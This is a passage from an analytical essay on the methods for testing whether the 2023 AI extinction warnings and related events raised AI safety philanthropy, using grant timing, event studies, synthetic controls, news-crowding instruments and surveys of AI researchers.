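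Lag works the other way, because money often appears in the records long after the decision to spend it. For example, NSF published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), on 27 February 2023, fifteen days before GPT-4's release. The call offered $10 million in each of two fiscal years, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post announcing the call on the forum LessWrong, says it followed a year of negotiation, so the planning began in about early 2022, well before ChatGPT.

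| How an analyst dates the money | Date | What it seems to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Start of negotiations | About early 2022 | None of the events in dispute |
| Call for proposals | 27 February 2023 | ChatGPT |
| First awards | 31 October 2023 | GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement |

Researchers submitted the first round of proposals by 26 May 2023, four days before the extinction statement. NSF (2023) announced the first awards, totalling $10.9 million, five months after the statement and the day before Bletchley. Someone with only the award date could take the funding for a response to either event.

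Interviews can reinforce the mistake. Michael Littman, who ran the NSF division responsible, told Federal News Network that the agency was striving to "respond to the moment" now that AI had reached the mainstream. He was talking about NSF's AI work in general, but a reader could easily take his remark as an explanation for a programme whose planning predates ChatGPT.

An analyst should therefore date each grant by the decision to spend the money, or by the call for proposals if the decision date isn't public. Most databases give the award date, which is the worst choice. For grants that staff find themselves, the best date is probably when senior staff first approved an investigation. Funders have this date in their files and could publish it with little effort. Even a call can come well after the decision, as the year of negotiation at NSF shows, so an analyst should treat the call date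 as the latest plausible date for the decision.

The NSF programme also allows a small test that nobody seems to have run. Its second deadline, 16 January 2024, came after both the statement and Bletchley. The funder, the text of the call and the planned budget were the same in both rounds, so a change in the money on offer could not explain a change in what researchers proposed. Of the 11 projects NSF funded in the first round, only Harvard's had generative AI in its title, and several others were about robots, self-driving cars or power systems. If the second round moved sharply towards language models and long-term risk, that would show applicants responding to something that happened between the rounds, but GPT-4's growing use would explain the change as well as the warnings would.

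### Was funding already rising?

Suppose an analyst compares AI safety funding with something else, such as grants for another cause, to see whether AI safety funding grew faster after the statement. The comparison is fair only if the two would have grown in parallel without the statement. Nobody can observe that, so analysts usually run a pre-trend test, which checks whether the gap between the two was stable in the years before the event. If it was, they assume it would have stayed stable.

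Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* describes two weaknesses of these tests. One is low power, meaning that a test often misses a real trend. Suppose AI safety grants had been growing 10 percentage points a year faster than the comparison, and that the estimate of each year's gap has a standard error of 15 points. The test flags a gap only if the estimated gap exceeds about 29 points, so it has roughly a 10% chance of detecting the real one. Otherwise, the analyst reports that the trends were parallel. By 2025 the old trend alone would have opened a 30-point gap since 2022, which the analyst would wrongly attribute to the statement.

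The other weakness is that passing the test can make the bias worse. If AI safety grants were already rising faster before the event, the data look flat mainly when the last year before it was unusually low by chance. That year is also the baseline for everything afterwards, so a low value makes the later rise look bigger. An analyst who publishes only after passing the test is therefore selecting for unusually low baselines.

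A flat earlier trend also can't separate the effects of simultaneous events. Roth gives the example of states that raise their minimum wage and reform unemployment insurance at the same time. Even if the earlier trends are perfectly parallel, they don't show which policy mattered. The same problem arises when trying to distinguish the effect of GPT-4 from that of the pause letter.

Rambachan and Roth (2023, *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*) suggest replacing the yes-or-no test with a limit on how far the trends could have diverged without the event. One version, called bounds on relative magnitudes in *HonestDiD*, software for the method, sets the limit at a multiple of the worst divergence before the event. Suppose the largest yearly change in the gap before 2023 was 10 points, and the gap then widened by 30 points in 2023. Ignoring sampling error, a multiple of one lets other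 causes account for up to 10 points in either direction, so the effect lies between 20 and 40 points. With a multiple of three, it lies between zero and 60. An analyst can therefore conclude that the event had an effect only by assuming that other causes changed the gap in 2023 by less than three times the largest earlier change.

This is more honest, but it makes an effect on AI safety funding hard to detect. Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grants had been nearly doubling each year. If funding for the comparison cause had been flat, even a multiple of one would allow the grants to nearly double again in 2023 for reasons unconnected with any statement. Only a very large increase would stand out, and the grants barely rose that year.

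### Placebo dates and statistical power

Without a good comparison, an analyst can still ask whether 2023 was unusual by the funder's own standards. The method is to pretend that the event happened in some other year, calculate the abnormal change for that year, and repeat this for every year available. These fake events are placebos. The p-value, or the chance of a result at least this extreme if the event did nothing, is

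p = (1 + placebos with a change at least as large) ÷ (placebos + 1)

Open Philanthropy began supporting work on AI risk in 2015, which gives eight placebo years to compare with 2023. If 2023 ranks above all eight, p is 1/9, or 0.11. That is the lowest possible value, so the study cannot reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. Reaching it would take 19 placebo years, going back to 2004, when there was hardly any AI safety funding to measure. If the analyst uses year-to-year changes, 2015 has no earlier year to compare with and the minimum rises to 1/8. Testing for either a rise or a fall doubles the minimum.

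Quarterly data don't solve this, because neighbouring quarters share the same staff, budgets and multi-year commitments. The 32 earlier quarters give a minimum p-value of 1/33, or 0.03, but they are worth far fewer than 32 independent observations. Quarterly data also don't help separate the effect of the statement from that of the taskforce.

Large grants further weaken the test. Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, and $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI. For 2023 to rank first, its increase would have had to exceed $36.6 million. Without the OpenAI grant, the 2017 increase would have been only $6.6 million. Dropping such grants as outliers could remove the effect being tested, because a badly frightened funder might well respond with one very large grant. Counting grants instead of dollars would give a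 $50,000 grant the same weight as a $30 million one.

A study of one funder would also often miss a real effect. Suppose the funder's yearly changes follow a bell curve, and the statement added one standard deviation, a typical yearly swing. The event year would then rank first of nine only about 36% of the time. If the statement added two standard deviations, it would rank first about 69% of the time. Even when the event year ranks first, p is no lower than 0.11. Such a study is therefore weak evidence whether or not it finds an effect.

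Adding funders improves an estimate of one date's effect less than the larger sample suggests, because all of them are exposed to the same statement, AI models and stock market in the same year. Ten funders over nine years make 90 data points, but for this purpose they are closer to nine observations.

### What daily prices allow

Grant data do not permit this kind of event study, but economists have run one using financial markets. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bonds around 30 AI model release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term bonds should be sensitive to beliefs about AI, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in the future or expect to die before then. Either belief should push interest rates up.

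Yields on long-term bonds fell around the average model release, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines began before the releases, which may reflect leaks, since some outsiders get to use models early. The event window therefore starts up to 30 trading days before each release.

The 30 windows overlap heavily, so Andrews and Farboodi used a regression in which one trading day can count as, say, both ten days after one release and five days before another. They tested the result by replacing the real dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times, and by keeping the dates but sliding the whole series of bond yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the site Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. The table gives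 the p-values after correcting for the number of bonds tested.

| Releases | Trading days either side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 after which forecasts moved earlier | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 after which forecasts moved earlier | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 after which forecasts moved later | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
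| 13 after which forecasts moved later | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

Even with daily data and 30 events, the result for all releases is significant with one window but not the other. Grant data would still show far less. Investors can act within seconds, every trading day adds an observation, and the researchers can draw thousands of placebo dates. They can also check whether a single event drives the result, which matters because Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before GPT-4's release, and a banking crisis moves bond yields a lot. Andrews and Farboodi dropped every possible set of one, two or three dates, and the pattern around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward kept its direction, though it sometimes lost significance. A study of the extinction statement alone cannot run this check because it has only one event.

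The choice of events can still change the answer. The first version of the bond study, from July 2025, mostly left out open models, which anybody can download. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added them. Of his 47 models, 23 were open and 24 closed. Long-term yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around closed releases and rose by about the same around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference depending on which way the Metaculus forecast had moved, which is hard to reconcile with the later results of Andrews and Farboodi. A list of framing events would leave even more room for choice. An analyst who included the pause letter and Hinton's resignation but left out Bletchley could easily get a different result from one who did the reverse.

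A clean price response also doesn't show which belief changed. In the simplest model, yields fall after a release because investors expect growth to be about 0.05 percentage points a year slower, or because they think the annual probability of an extreme outcome is about 0.1 percentage points lower. Other economists explain the fall without pessimism about growth. For example, AI gains may go to rich households that save much of their income and buy safe bonds. A jump in grants wouldn't show which belief changed either.

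The market studies do not isolate warnings either. The extinction statement came 28 trading days before Claude 2, so it falls inside the longer of the two windows around that release. Bletchley falls inside the windows for Grok, Claude 2.1 and Google's Gemini. The apparent effect of model releases on bonds could therefore include some effect of warnings. Studying bond yields only on the day of the statement, 30 May 2023, would not help, because the US House of Representatives voted on the debt ceiling the next day, and that mattered much more to holders of government bonds.

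*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) comes closest to measuring warnings day by day. Shen took 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025, sorted their topics into types of risk, and tested whether shares that move with news about each type earn different returns. Such articles rose from 0.31% of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a sharp increase after 2022. Only the misinformation series had a reliable link to returns. The articles behind its peaks were mostly about regulation, including the EU's AI Act, US executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen suggests that these peaks signalled clearer policy, which investors like. None of her four series covered failures of AI systems themselves, the category closest to extinction risk, so the study cannot show how markets respond to that kind of warning.

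### Warnings compared with test results and incidents

Evidence events are dated pieces of information about how dangerous AI is, such as a test result or an accident. They make a useful contrast with framing events. If funders respond to evidence, grants should rise after a worrying test that few newspapers covered, and if they respond to attention, grants should rise after a famous statement with no new findings. There are also far more evidence events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches 1,901 AI incidents to what the companies involved told investors, and a study of hundreds of events could have statistical power that a study of a single statement cannot.

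Few people have tried an event study here, even with share prices. *Whose Risks Count?* leaves the link between incidents and stock returns to later work. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) calculated abnormal returns, but for only five American firms. It found an average short-term loss of 21%, against 0.13% over three days for the financial industry as a whole. A 21% loss is very large, and one or two bad cases can dominate an average over five firms, so I would not rely on that average.

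The dates of evidence events are less clear than those of statements. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. Some people, however, learn test results early. Andrews and Farboodi note that the evaluation group METR had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before its release, and that the British and American safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before the public could use it. A funder that knows the testers might hear the results before they are public. The event date should be the day the funder found out, which outsiders seldom know.

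Reports of incidents also depend on attention. Abraham and colleagues explain that reports can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists have become more interested. The extinction statement probably made journalists more interested, so this framing event could have raised the count of reported incidents after May 2023, and an analyst might mistake the rise for new evidence of risk.

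Evidence can also turn into framing. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post saying that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model." According to Abraham and colleagues, the *Guardian* ran a story four days later on fraud at an "industrial scale" and called the post a study. A funder that gave money the following month could have been responding to the incidents, the post or the headline. Test results that evaluators shared with funders but newspapers didn't cover would be the most useful events for telling these apart. Funders could supply a list of these results and the dates they heard about them.

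## What could stand in for the missing counterfactual?

We cannot observe a 2023 in which the Center for AI Safety published nothing and Britain held no summit. To estimate how much either event added to AI safety funding, an analyst needs a substitute for that year, such as funding for another cause or a mix of causes, or giving by funders who happened to miss the news. Economists have used similar methods to measure the effect of a tobacco law on smoking and of television news on disaster relief. AI safety funding meets few of the conditions that made those studies work.

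### A control inside one funder

Difference-in-differences takes the change in the funding under study and subtracts the change over the same period in a control, which is other funding that the event did not affect. The method gives the right answer only if the two would have changed by the same amount without the event.

Coefficient Giving makes a convenient example because it published totals for both AI and biosecurity, which covers protection against pandemics and biological weapons.

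| Area | 2024 | 2025 | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | $183 million | 2.09-fold |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | $35 million | 2.17-fold |

If AI funding would otherwise have grown at the same rate as biosecurity funding, it would have risen 2.17-fold, to $364 million. It reached $351 million, so the estimated effect of anything specific to AI is −$13 million, close to zero. On this reading, AI funding grew along with the funder's overall giving. The pattern seems to have continued in 2026. By September, Coefficient Giving had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity, a pace of at least $200 million a year, or about three times the 2025 total. It expected AI funding to pass $1 billion, also nearly three times the 2025 total.

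Subtracting dollars instead of growth rates changes the answer completely. AI funding rose by $183 million and biosecurity funding by $35 million, which gives an effect of $148 million. The growth-rate calculation assumes that the two areas would otherwise have grown by the same percentage, while the dollar calculation assumes the same amount. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) proves that the choice is harmless only if a parallel-trends condition holds for the entire distribution of outcomes, not just the average. Random assignment would guarantee that, but nobody assigned Coefficient Giving's causes at random. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, notes that the right form is often not obvious.

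Percentages make more sense here, because the AI programme was more than five times as large and a richer donor would probably expand both in proportion. But when the control is small, one grant can change its percentage growth a lot. Without one $10 million grant, biosecurity would have grown 1.83-fold, and the estimated effect on AI funding would be +$43 million instead of −$13 million.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the extinction statement or Bletchley, because both came before the baseline year, 2024. To do that, an analyst would need 2022 and 2023 totals for both areas, using the same definition. The example does test whether something specific to AI drove the later growth.

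### Why biosecurity is a flawed control

An advantage of comparing AI safety with biosecurity is that they share a funder. Coefficient Giving says it has shortened its investigations and is expanding early to prepare for a possible wave of new donors. Both changes apply to both areas, so subtracting the trend in biosecurity funding from the trend in AI safety funding removes their effect.

Comparing AI safety with biosecurity funding also removes part of what the analyst wants to measure. AI may make it easier to create dangerous pathogens, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, describes the biosecurity fund as covering biological threats that AI amplifies. New evidence about AI could therefore raise both budgets. Suppose both would have grown by 40% in an ordinary year, and alarming news about AI then raised each by another 50%. Each budget would be 2.1 times its original size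 (1.4 × 1.5), and the difference in growth would be zero despite the effect of the news.

The extinction statement is especially hard to study this way because it named pandemics alongside AI, so a donor it persuaded might well have given to biosecurity.

Competition for the same money causes the opposite error. If a headline leads the funder to move $10 million to AI from biosecurity, the control, the comparison shows an effect of $20 million, twice the true increase in AI funding. Since one error makes the effect look too small and the other makes it look too big, the nil result doesn't set a lower limit on the effect.

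### Other possible controls

Global health and farm animal welfare have less to do with AI than biosecurity does. Coefficient Giving approved over $400 million for them in 2025, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026), so a single grant would not change the total much. But their funding responds to things that hardly affect AI safety, such as cuts in government aid. The earlier comparison with everything else in the portfolio left about $130 million of AI's 2025 growth unexplained, while the comparison with biosecurity leaves none of it unexplained.

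*Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), Jacco's compilation of grants from the effective altruism movement, at least covers the right years. In its first version, grants for long-term risks, mostly AI and pandemics, fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, while grants for global health fell by 9% and those for animal welfare by 23%. The warnings of 2023 therefore appear to have lowered funding for long-term risks by 4 percentage points if global health is the control, and raised it by 10 points if animal welfare is. Neither estimate is very reliable, because that version was missing grants and FTX collapsed late in 2022.

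Nuclear risk attracts similar donors, but it is an imperfect comparison. The extinction statement also named nuclear war, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had given donors a separate reason to worry about it fifteen months earlier.

Other funders of work on global risks give so much to AI that they leave little other funding to compare it with. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that 7% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's roughly $34 million, or about $2.4 million, went to biosecurity. One or two grants could double that amount.

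An analyst might instead compare AI safety funding in countries where newspapers covered the statement heavily with funding in countries where they hardly mentioned it. But coverage is not random. Garg and Fetzer (2025) found that media coverage of disasters abroad rises with the number of deaths, especially between countries with strong social ties. By analogy, the countries that covered the statement most probably had more researchers and companies working on AI, and their safety funding might have grown faster even without the coverage. The same few donors also give across borders, so a grant to a group in a country with little coverage may come from a donor in California who read a lot about the statement.

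### Blending several controls

When no single control is good enough, a weighted mixture of several may do better. Synthetic control uses this idea, and *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) describes the method as a formal way to choose the comparison.

The analyst takes a pool of units that the event did not affect and chooses a weight for each so that their weighted average matches the affected unit as closely as possible before the event. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The estimated effect is the gap between the affected unit and this weighted average after the event. In this invented example, the event happens between years 3 and 4, and the figures are an index of funding.

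| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10 | 14 | 18 | 30 |
| Cause A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Cause B | 10 | 16 | 22 | 28 |
| Half A, half B | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |

Neither cause alone resembles AI safety, but an equal mixture of the two matches it exactly for three years. The mixture reaches 22 in year 4, so the estimated effect is 8. Using only cause A would give an estimated effect of 14, and using only cause B would give 2.

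In practice, researchers usually match other characteristics as well, and give more importance to those that best predict the outcome. Abadie's running example is the effect of reunification in 1990 on West Germany's income per person. The mixture is 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. Its average income per person in the 1980s was $15,802, compared with $15,809 for the real West Germany and $13,669 for all 16 countries in the pool.

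In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used the method to estimate that California's 1988 tobacco programme cut cigarette sales by almost 20 packs per person a year. They had 19 years of earlier data and 38 comparison states, five of which received weight: Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. As a placebo test, they repeated the analysis for each of the other states as if it had passed the law. None showed as large a break from its earlier fit, so California ranked first of 39. If the law had been assigned to a state at random, the probability of that ranking would be 1/39, or 0.026.

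The largest AI safety funder has only eight years of records before 2023, and an analyst might find seven or eight causes to compare. If AI safety ranked first among those causes, that would be no stronger evidence than 2023 ranking first against eight placebo years.

A short record also makes a good match less meaningful, because annual grant totals are noisy and a mixture can match the noise by chance, then predict poorly after the event. Abadie explains that this risk grows with few earlier periods and many candidates for the mixture. Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida (2022), in *Synthetic Controls in Action*, recommend checking the match on data not used to choose the weights. Splitting eight years in half would leave four for choosing the weights and four for checking the match, and the OpenAI grant dominates one of those years.

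The method fails for extreme cases. New Hampshire sold more cigarettes per person than any other state in the pool in every year before 1988, so no mixture of the others could reach its level. The average squared error of its match was 3,437, compared with about 3 for California. AI safety may have the same problem because it grew so fast. If the index in the table had gone 10, 20, 30, the closest mixture would have been cause B alone, which was already 8 points short before the event. Abadie suggests matching growth rates when levels won't fit, but using year-to-year changes magnifies the noise.

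The pool also has to exclude anything the event affected. Abadie and colleagues dropped eleven states that had adopted their own tobacco programmes or sharply raised cigarette taxes. Doing the same for the extinction statement would mean dropping pandemics and nuclear war, the causes most like AI safety. That would leave causes such as schools, museums and malaria to stand in for AI safety.

Different methods can give different estimates even from good data. *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences (SDID) in Stata*, a tutorial, applies three methods to the California figures. Ordinary difference-in-differences gives a fall of 27 packs per person, synthetic control 19, and a hybrid of the two 16. All three estimates show that the law reduced smoking, but the largest is 1.75 times the smallest. With AI grants, the estimates might even differ in direction.

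Synthetic control would be more useful for a future event. Its weights depend only on data from before the event, so an analyst could publish them before the next big summit. That would show that the analyst hadn't tried different mixtures until one gave the desired answer.

### When other news gets in the way

Another approach is to look for chance events that change how much attention something gets without changing how serious it is. Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, found such events in the television schedule.

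In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, whose victims received no US relief. A year earlier, when there was less competing news, a similar Indian storm had made the evening bulletins. Two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" studies 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002. About 10% appeared on the network news, and about 20% received relief from the government's disaster office. Comparing covered disasters with ignored ones would mislead, because worse disasters get both more news and more aid. The paper therefore uses other news as an instrument, meaning something that affects coverage and can affect the aid decision only through coverage. It measures competing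 news by the time that bulletins gave to their top three stories, and it also uses the Olympic Games as a source of competing news.

| Competing news | Chance of coverage | Chance of relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 more minutes on the top three stories | −4 percentage points | −3 percentage points |
| Olympic Games under way | −5 points | −6 points |

The first row shows how an instrument works. If competing news keeps 4 in every 100 disasters off the bulletins, and 3 in every 100 lose relief as a result, then about three of every four disasters that lost coverage lost relief because of it. The full calculation, which uses both kinds of competing news, puts the effect of coverage on the chance of relief at 68 percentage points, with a standard error of 25.

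That large figure applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news only if little else is happening that day. The average effect across all disasters is probably no more than 16 points, since many are so severe or so small that coverage doesn't change whether they receive relief. Eisensee and Strömberg give the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake as an example of a disaster that was certain to receive relief regardless of coverage.

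Busy news might also distract officials themselves. To test this, the researchers left out the busiest third of each year's news and checked whether an unusually quiet period made officials more generous. It did, and it is hard to see how a lack of other news would have that effect except through the extra coverage.

For AI, the same design would test whether warnings and incidents that came out on busy news days led to fewer grants than similar ones on quiet days. We could learn little from it about the extinction statement, which was probably too big a story for other news to push aside. It would suit the many smaller events, such as worrying test results, minor accidents and open letters from less famous people.

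Timing is a serious problem, however. Earthquakes happen regardless of what else is in the news, but the organisers of an open letter choose when to publish, and those with the strongest letter may choose the best date. Unplanned incidents are therefore safer to use. Television bulletins also had a fixed length, so one story pushed out another, whereas websites and newsletters always have room for more. A specialist funder who reads every incident report would hardly be distracted by the Olympics, so the design would measure only the response of less attentive donors.

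It would also need more events than seem to exist. If everything else were as favourable as in the disaster study, the 1,901 incidents in *Whose Risks Count?* would give a standard error of about 41 points, so a 68-point effect would fall short of the usual threshold of about two standard errors. With 200 incidents, the standard error would be about 128 points, larger than any possible effect.

### Firms that a hurricane missed

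Eisensee and Strömberg could not tell why coverage led to aid. It might have prompted voters to complain, offered politicians good publicity, or shown officials what the public cared about. Research on hurricanes comes closer to isolating salience, because the danger to the people studied had not changed.

*Do managers overreact to salient risks?* (Dessaint and Matray, 2017) studies 15 hurricanes that hit the United States between 1989 and 2008, each causing more than $5 billion of damage. For each damaged county, it takes the five nearest undamaged counties and compares companies headquartered there, which had narrowly escaped damage, with companies farther away.

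Managers can learn almost nothing about future hurricane risk from a single hurricane. About two a year have struck the US mainland since 1850, with no trend, and a strike does not make another in the same region more likely. Yet nearby companies that escaped a hurricane raised their cash holdings by 1.1 percentage points of total assets relative to distant companies, or about $15 million each on average. The increase built up over four quarters and disappeared over the following year.

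The reaction was large for the danger involved. A direct hit reduced a company's market value by about $14 million on average, and the chance of one was about 6%, so the expected loss was less than $1 million. Holding some spare cash is sensible insurance, but investors valued the extra cash less than they had valued cash before, which suggests they saw it as waste.

The managers don't seem to have been learning about a risk they had overlooked. A manager who learns that hurricanes are dangerous should keep the extra cash, but these companies reduced their holdings again within about 21 months. The increase also appeared only the first and second times that a hurricane came close. Regional economic disruption doesn't explain the increase either, since US companies in earthquake zones also held more cash after violent earthquakes abroad.

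Professional investors react in similar ways. *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* (Alok, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that fund managers near a disaster avoided shares in the disaster zone much more than distant managers did. The difference faded with time, and the paper concluded that the nearby managers were not acting on better information. *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?* (Fich and Xu, 2025) examined 357,649 votes on environmental proposals and found that mutual funds in hurricane-hit areas became more likely to support such proposals at companies the hurricane had not touched. This is a little closer to AI safety funding, since a vote for an environmental proposal is an attempt to reduce a risk as well as to shelter from it.

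A version for AI would need funders who knew the same facts but differed in how vividly they experienced an event. Comparing foundations near Bletchley with similar ones elsewhere might not isolate vividness, because a foundation in London could also send someone to talk to ministers, and might then give more because it had learned that the government was listening. Fund managers' choices later produce profits or losses, which help researchers judge whether the managers were acting on information, but grants have no such check.

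The event would also have to reveal nothing new about the danger. Hurricane risk has been steady for more than a century, but AI changes every few months, and a near miss with an AI system usually shows something about what such systems can do. A film or anniversary that retells an incident funders had already studied would be a better candidate. Even then, the small sample would be a problem, because the hurricane study had 2,201 companies that had narrowly escaped and only a few dozen organisations fund AI safety on any scale.

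The timing of the hurricane effect is still a useful benchmark. If AI safety funding had followed the same path after May 2023, new commitments would have returned to their old level by about February 2025. But Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025. A single burst of salience therefore seems a poor explanation for the later growth, although new models and warnings kept appearing and could have renewed the effect.

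### What funders could record

Outsiders have to build these stand-ins because funders publish what they gave but little about what they would otherwise have done. A funder could fill much of that gap by keeping records that take a few hours a month.

The easiest substitute is a dated budget forecast. A funder that wrote down in December 2022 how much it expected to give to AI safety in each of the next three years would have its own estimate of the counterfactual. The forecast would not include the effects of GPT-4 or the extinction statement, so the gap between planned and actual spending could not separate the two. Comparing spending with the forecast would still remove growth the funder had already planned, which an outsider can only guess at.

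Dated estimates of the risk would be stronger evidence. Dessaint and Matray wanted to compare managers' estimates of the chance of a hurricane with the true chance, but they could not observe the estimates, so they used cash holdings as a substitute. Grantmakers could record their own estimates on the first of every month, including the probability of catastrophe, the likely date of transformative AI and how much good an extra $1 million would do. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI grants wrote in 2026 that their expected dates had moved closer, but gave no earlier and later figures. If a funder's giving doubled while its estimates did not change, salience would become a serious candidate explanation. If the estimates changed in April 2023, after GPT-4 and before the extinction statement, the statement could not have caused that change.

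Grantmakers should write down these estimates before they discuss a budget, since it is easy to raise one to justify a grant they already want to make.

Rejected applications matter too. Eisensee and Strömberg could study relief only because an independent database listed the disasters that received none. Grant databases list only successes, so they can't distinguish a funder that became more generous from one that received more good proposals. Suppose a funder scored every application and kept the scores, with these invented results before and after a warning:

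| Score | Requested before | Approved before | Requested after | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Middle | $20 million | $5 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| Low | $30 million | $0 | $60 million | $0 |
| Total | $60 million | $15 million | $120 million | $40 million |

Giving rose by $25 million, from $15 million to $40 million. Before the warning, the funder approved all of the money requested in the high band and a quarter of the money requested in the middle band. At those rates, the later applications would have received $30 million. So $15 million of the increase came from more applications, and the other $10 million came from a more generous standard for the middle band. The warning may have caused either change, but they are different effects, and a public list of grants would show only the $25 million total.

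Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for more, so the amount requested is partly the funder's decision, and the file should have a column for who proposed it. Scores can also drift, because a reviewer who has just read a month of headlines may rate the same project higher. The funder could test for drift by having reviewers score some old applications again, without dates, mixed in with new ones.

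Funders could also run an experiment on wording. With applicants' consent, they could randomly assign each reviewer one of two summaries of a project, with the rest of the application identical. One summary might say that the project aims to prevent human extinction from AI, and the other that it aims to prevent AI from causing the deaths of all people. Reviewers would know the wording was random, so they could not treat it as a hint about the applicant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in the scores, the funder would need about 350 reviews, half with each wording. A large application round could supply that many. The experiment would measure how sensitive reviewers are now, after years of argument about the word "extinction", and reviewers in the spring of 2023 may have reacted differently.

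## Did beliefs about AI risk change, and can wording alone change them?

Few funders have published dated estimates of AI risk, but researchers and forecasters have. If new evidence of danger drove the growth in funding, people who follow AI closely should have raised their risk estimates before funding grew. In the longest-running survey of AI researchers, the typical estimate of the chance of a catastrophe did not rise after 2022, although researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner. Either a higher risk estimate or an earlier expected date could justify more funding.

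Hardly any of the people in these surveys make grants. Their answers show how the events of 2023 affected researchers, forecasters and the public, but the few people who decide on AI safety funding may have reacted differently.

### Researchers moved the date more than the danger

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the 2022 and 2023 waves, whose respondents had all recently published in leading AI venues. The 2022 wave ran from 12 June to 3 August, before ChatGPT, and 738 people answered. The 2023 wave ran from 5 to 24 October, after GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement but before the Bletchley summit, and 2,778 people answered.

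| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that human-level AI turns out extremely badly, for example by causing extinction (median) | 5% | 5% |
| The same chance (mean) | 14% | 9% |
| Researchers who put that chance at 10% or more | 48% | 38% |
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance of being possible | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which full automation of all jobs has a 50% chance of being possible | 2164 | 2116 |
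| Researchers who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 68% | 70% |

Human-level AI here means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016. In a year full of warnings about extinction, the median stayed the same and the mean fell by about a third. AI Impacts invited authors from six venues in 2023 instead of two, but authors from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the larger sample probably doesn't explain the fall in the mean.

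Most of these researchers had probably heard the arguments about extinction before, so they had little to learn from the warnings. We can't rule out that the warnings raised their estimates while something else, such as using ChatGPT every day, lowered them.

Researchers' forecasts of when AI would reach milestones changed much more than their estimates of its risk. The expected year for human-level AI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then became 13 years earlier over the next 14 months, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Researchers also moved up their expected dates for 21 of 32 narrower milestones, although the average shift for these was only one year.

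The timing of the funding fits poorly with changes in researchers' forecasts. Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grants rose steeply between 2019 and 2022, when researchers' expected dates for advanced AI and their median estimate of the chance of disaster had hardly changed since 2016. The share who wanted more priority for safety research did rise, from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, but it rose only two more points in 2023, the year of the extinction statement. Funders may have formed their views separately from the average researcher, in which case the survey would be a poor measure of what funders believed.

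If human-level AI is expected sooner, an extra dollar is more valuable even if the danger is the same. The survey's dates allow a rough estimate of how much more. Respondents expected human-level AI in about 37 years in the 2022 survey and in 24 years in the 2023 survey. A field that spends $100 million a year would spend $3.7 billion before the first date and $2.4 billion before the second. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar does 54% more good in the second case.

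That calculation uses the median estimate of disaster, which did not change. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, which is 0.64 times its old value, and 1.54 × 0.64 is 0.99. A funder who adopted the researchers' mean answers would therefore have had no more reason to give in late 2023 than in 2022, while one who adopted the median answers would have had more reason to give.

No newer survey results are available to settle this. AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025 still described the 2024 survey results as coming soon, so the published surveys stop before AI agents became common and before most of the growth in funding.

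### Forecasters

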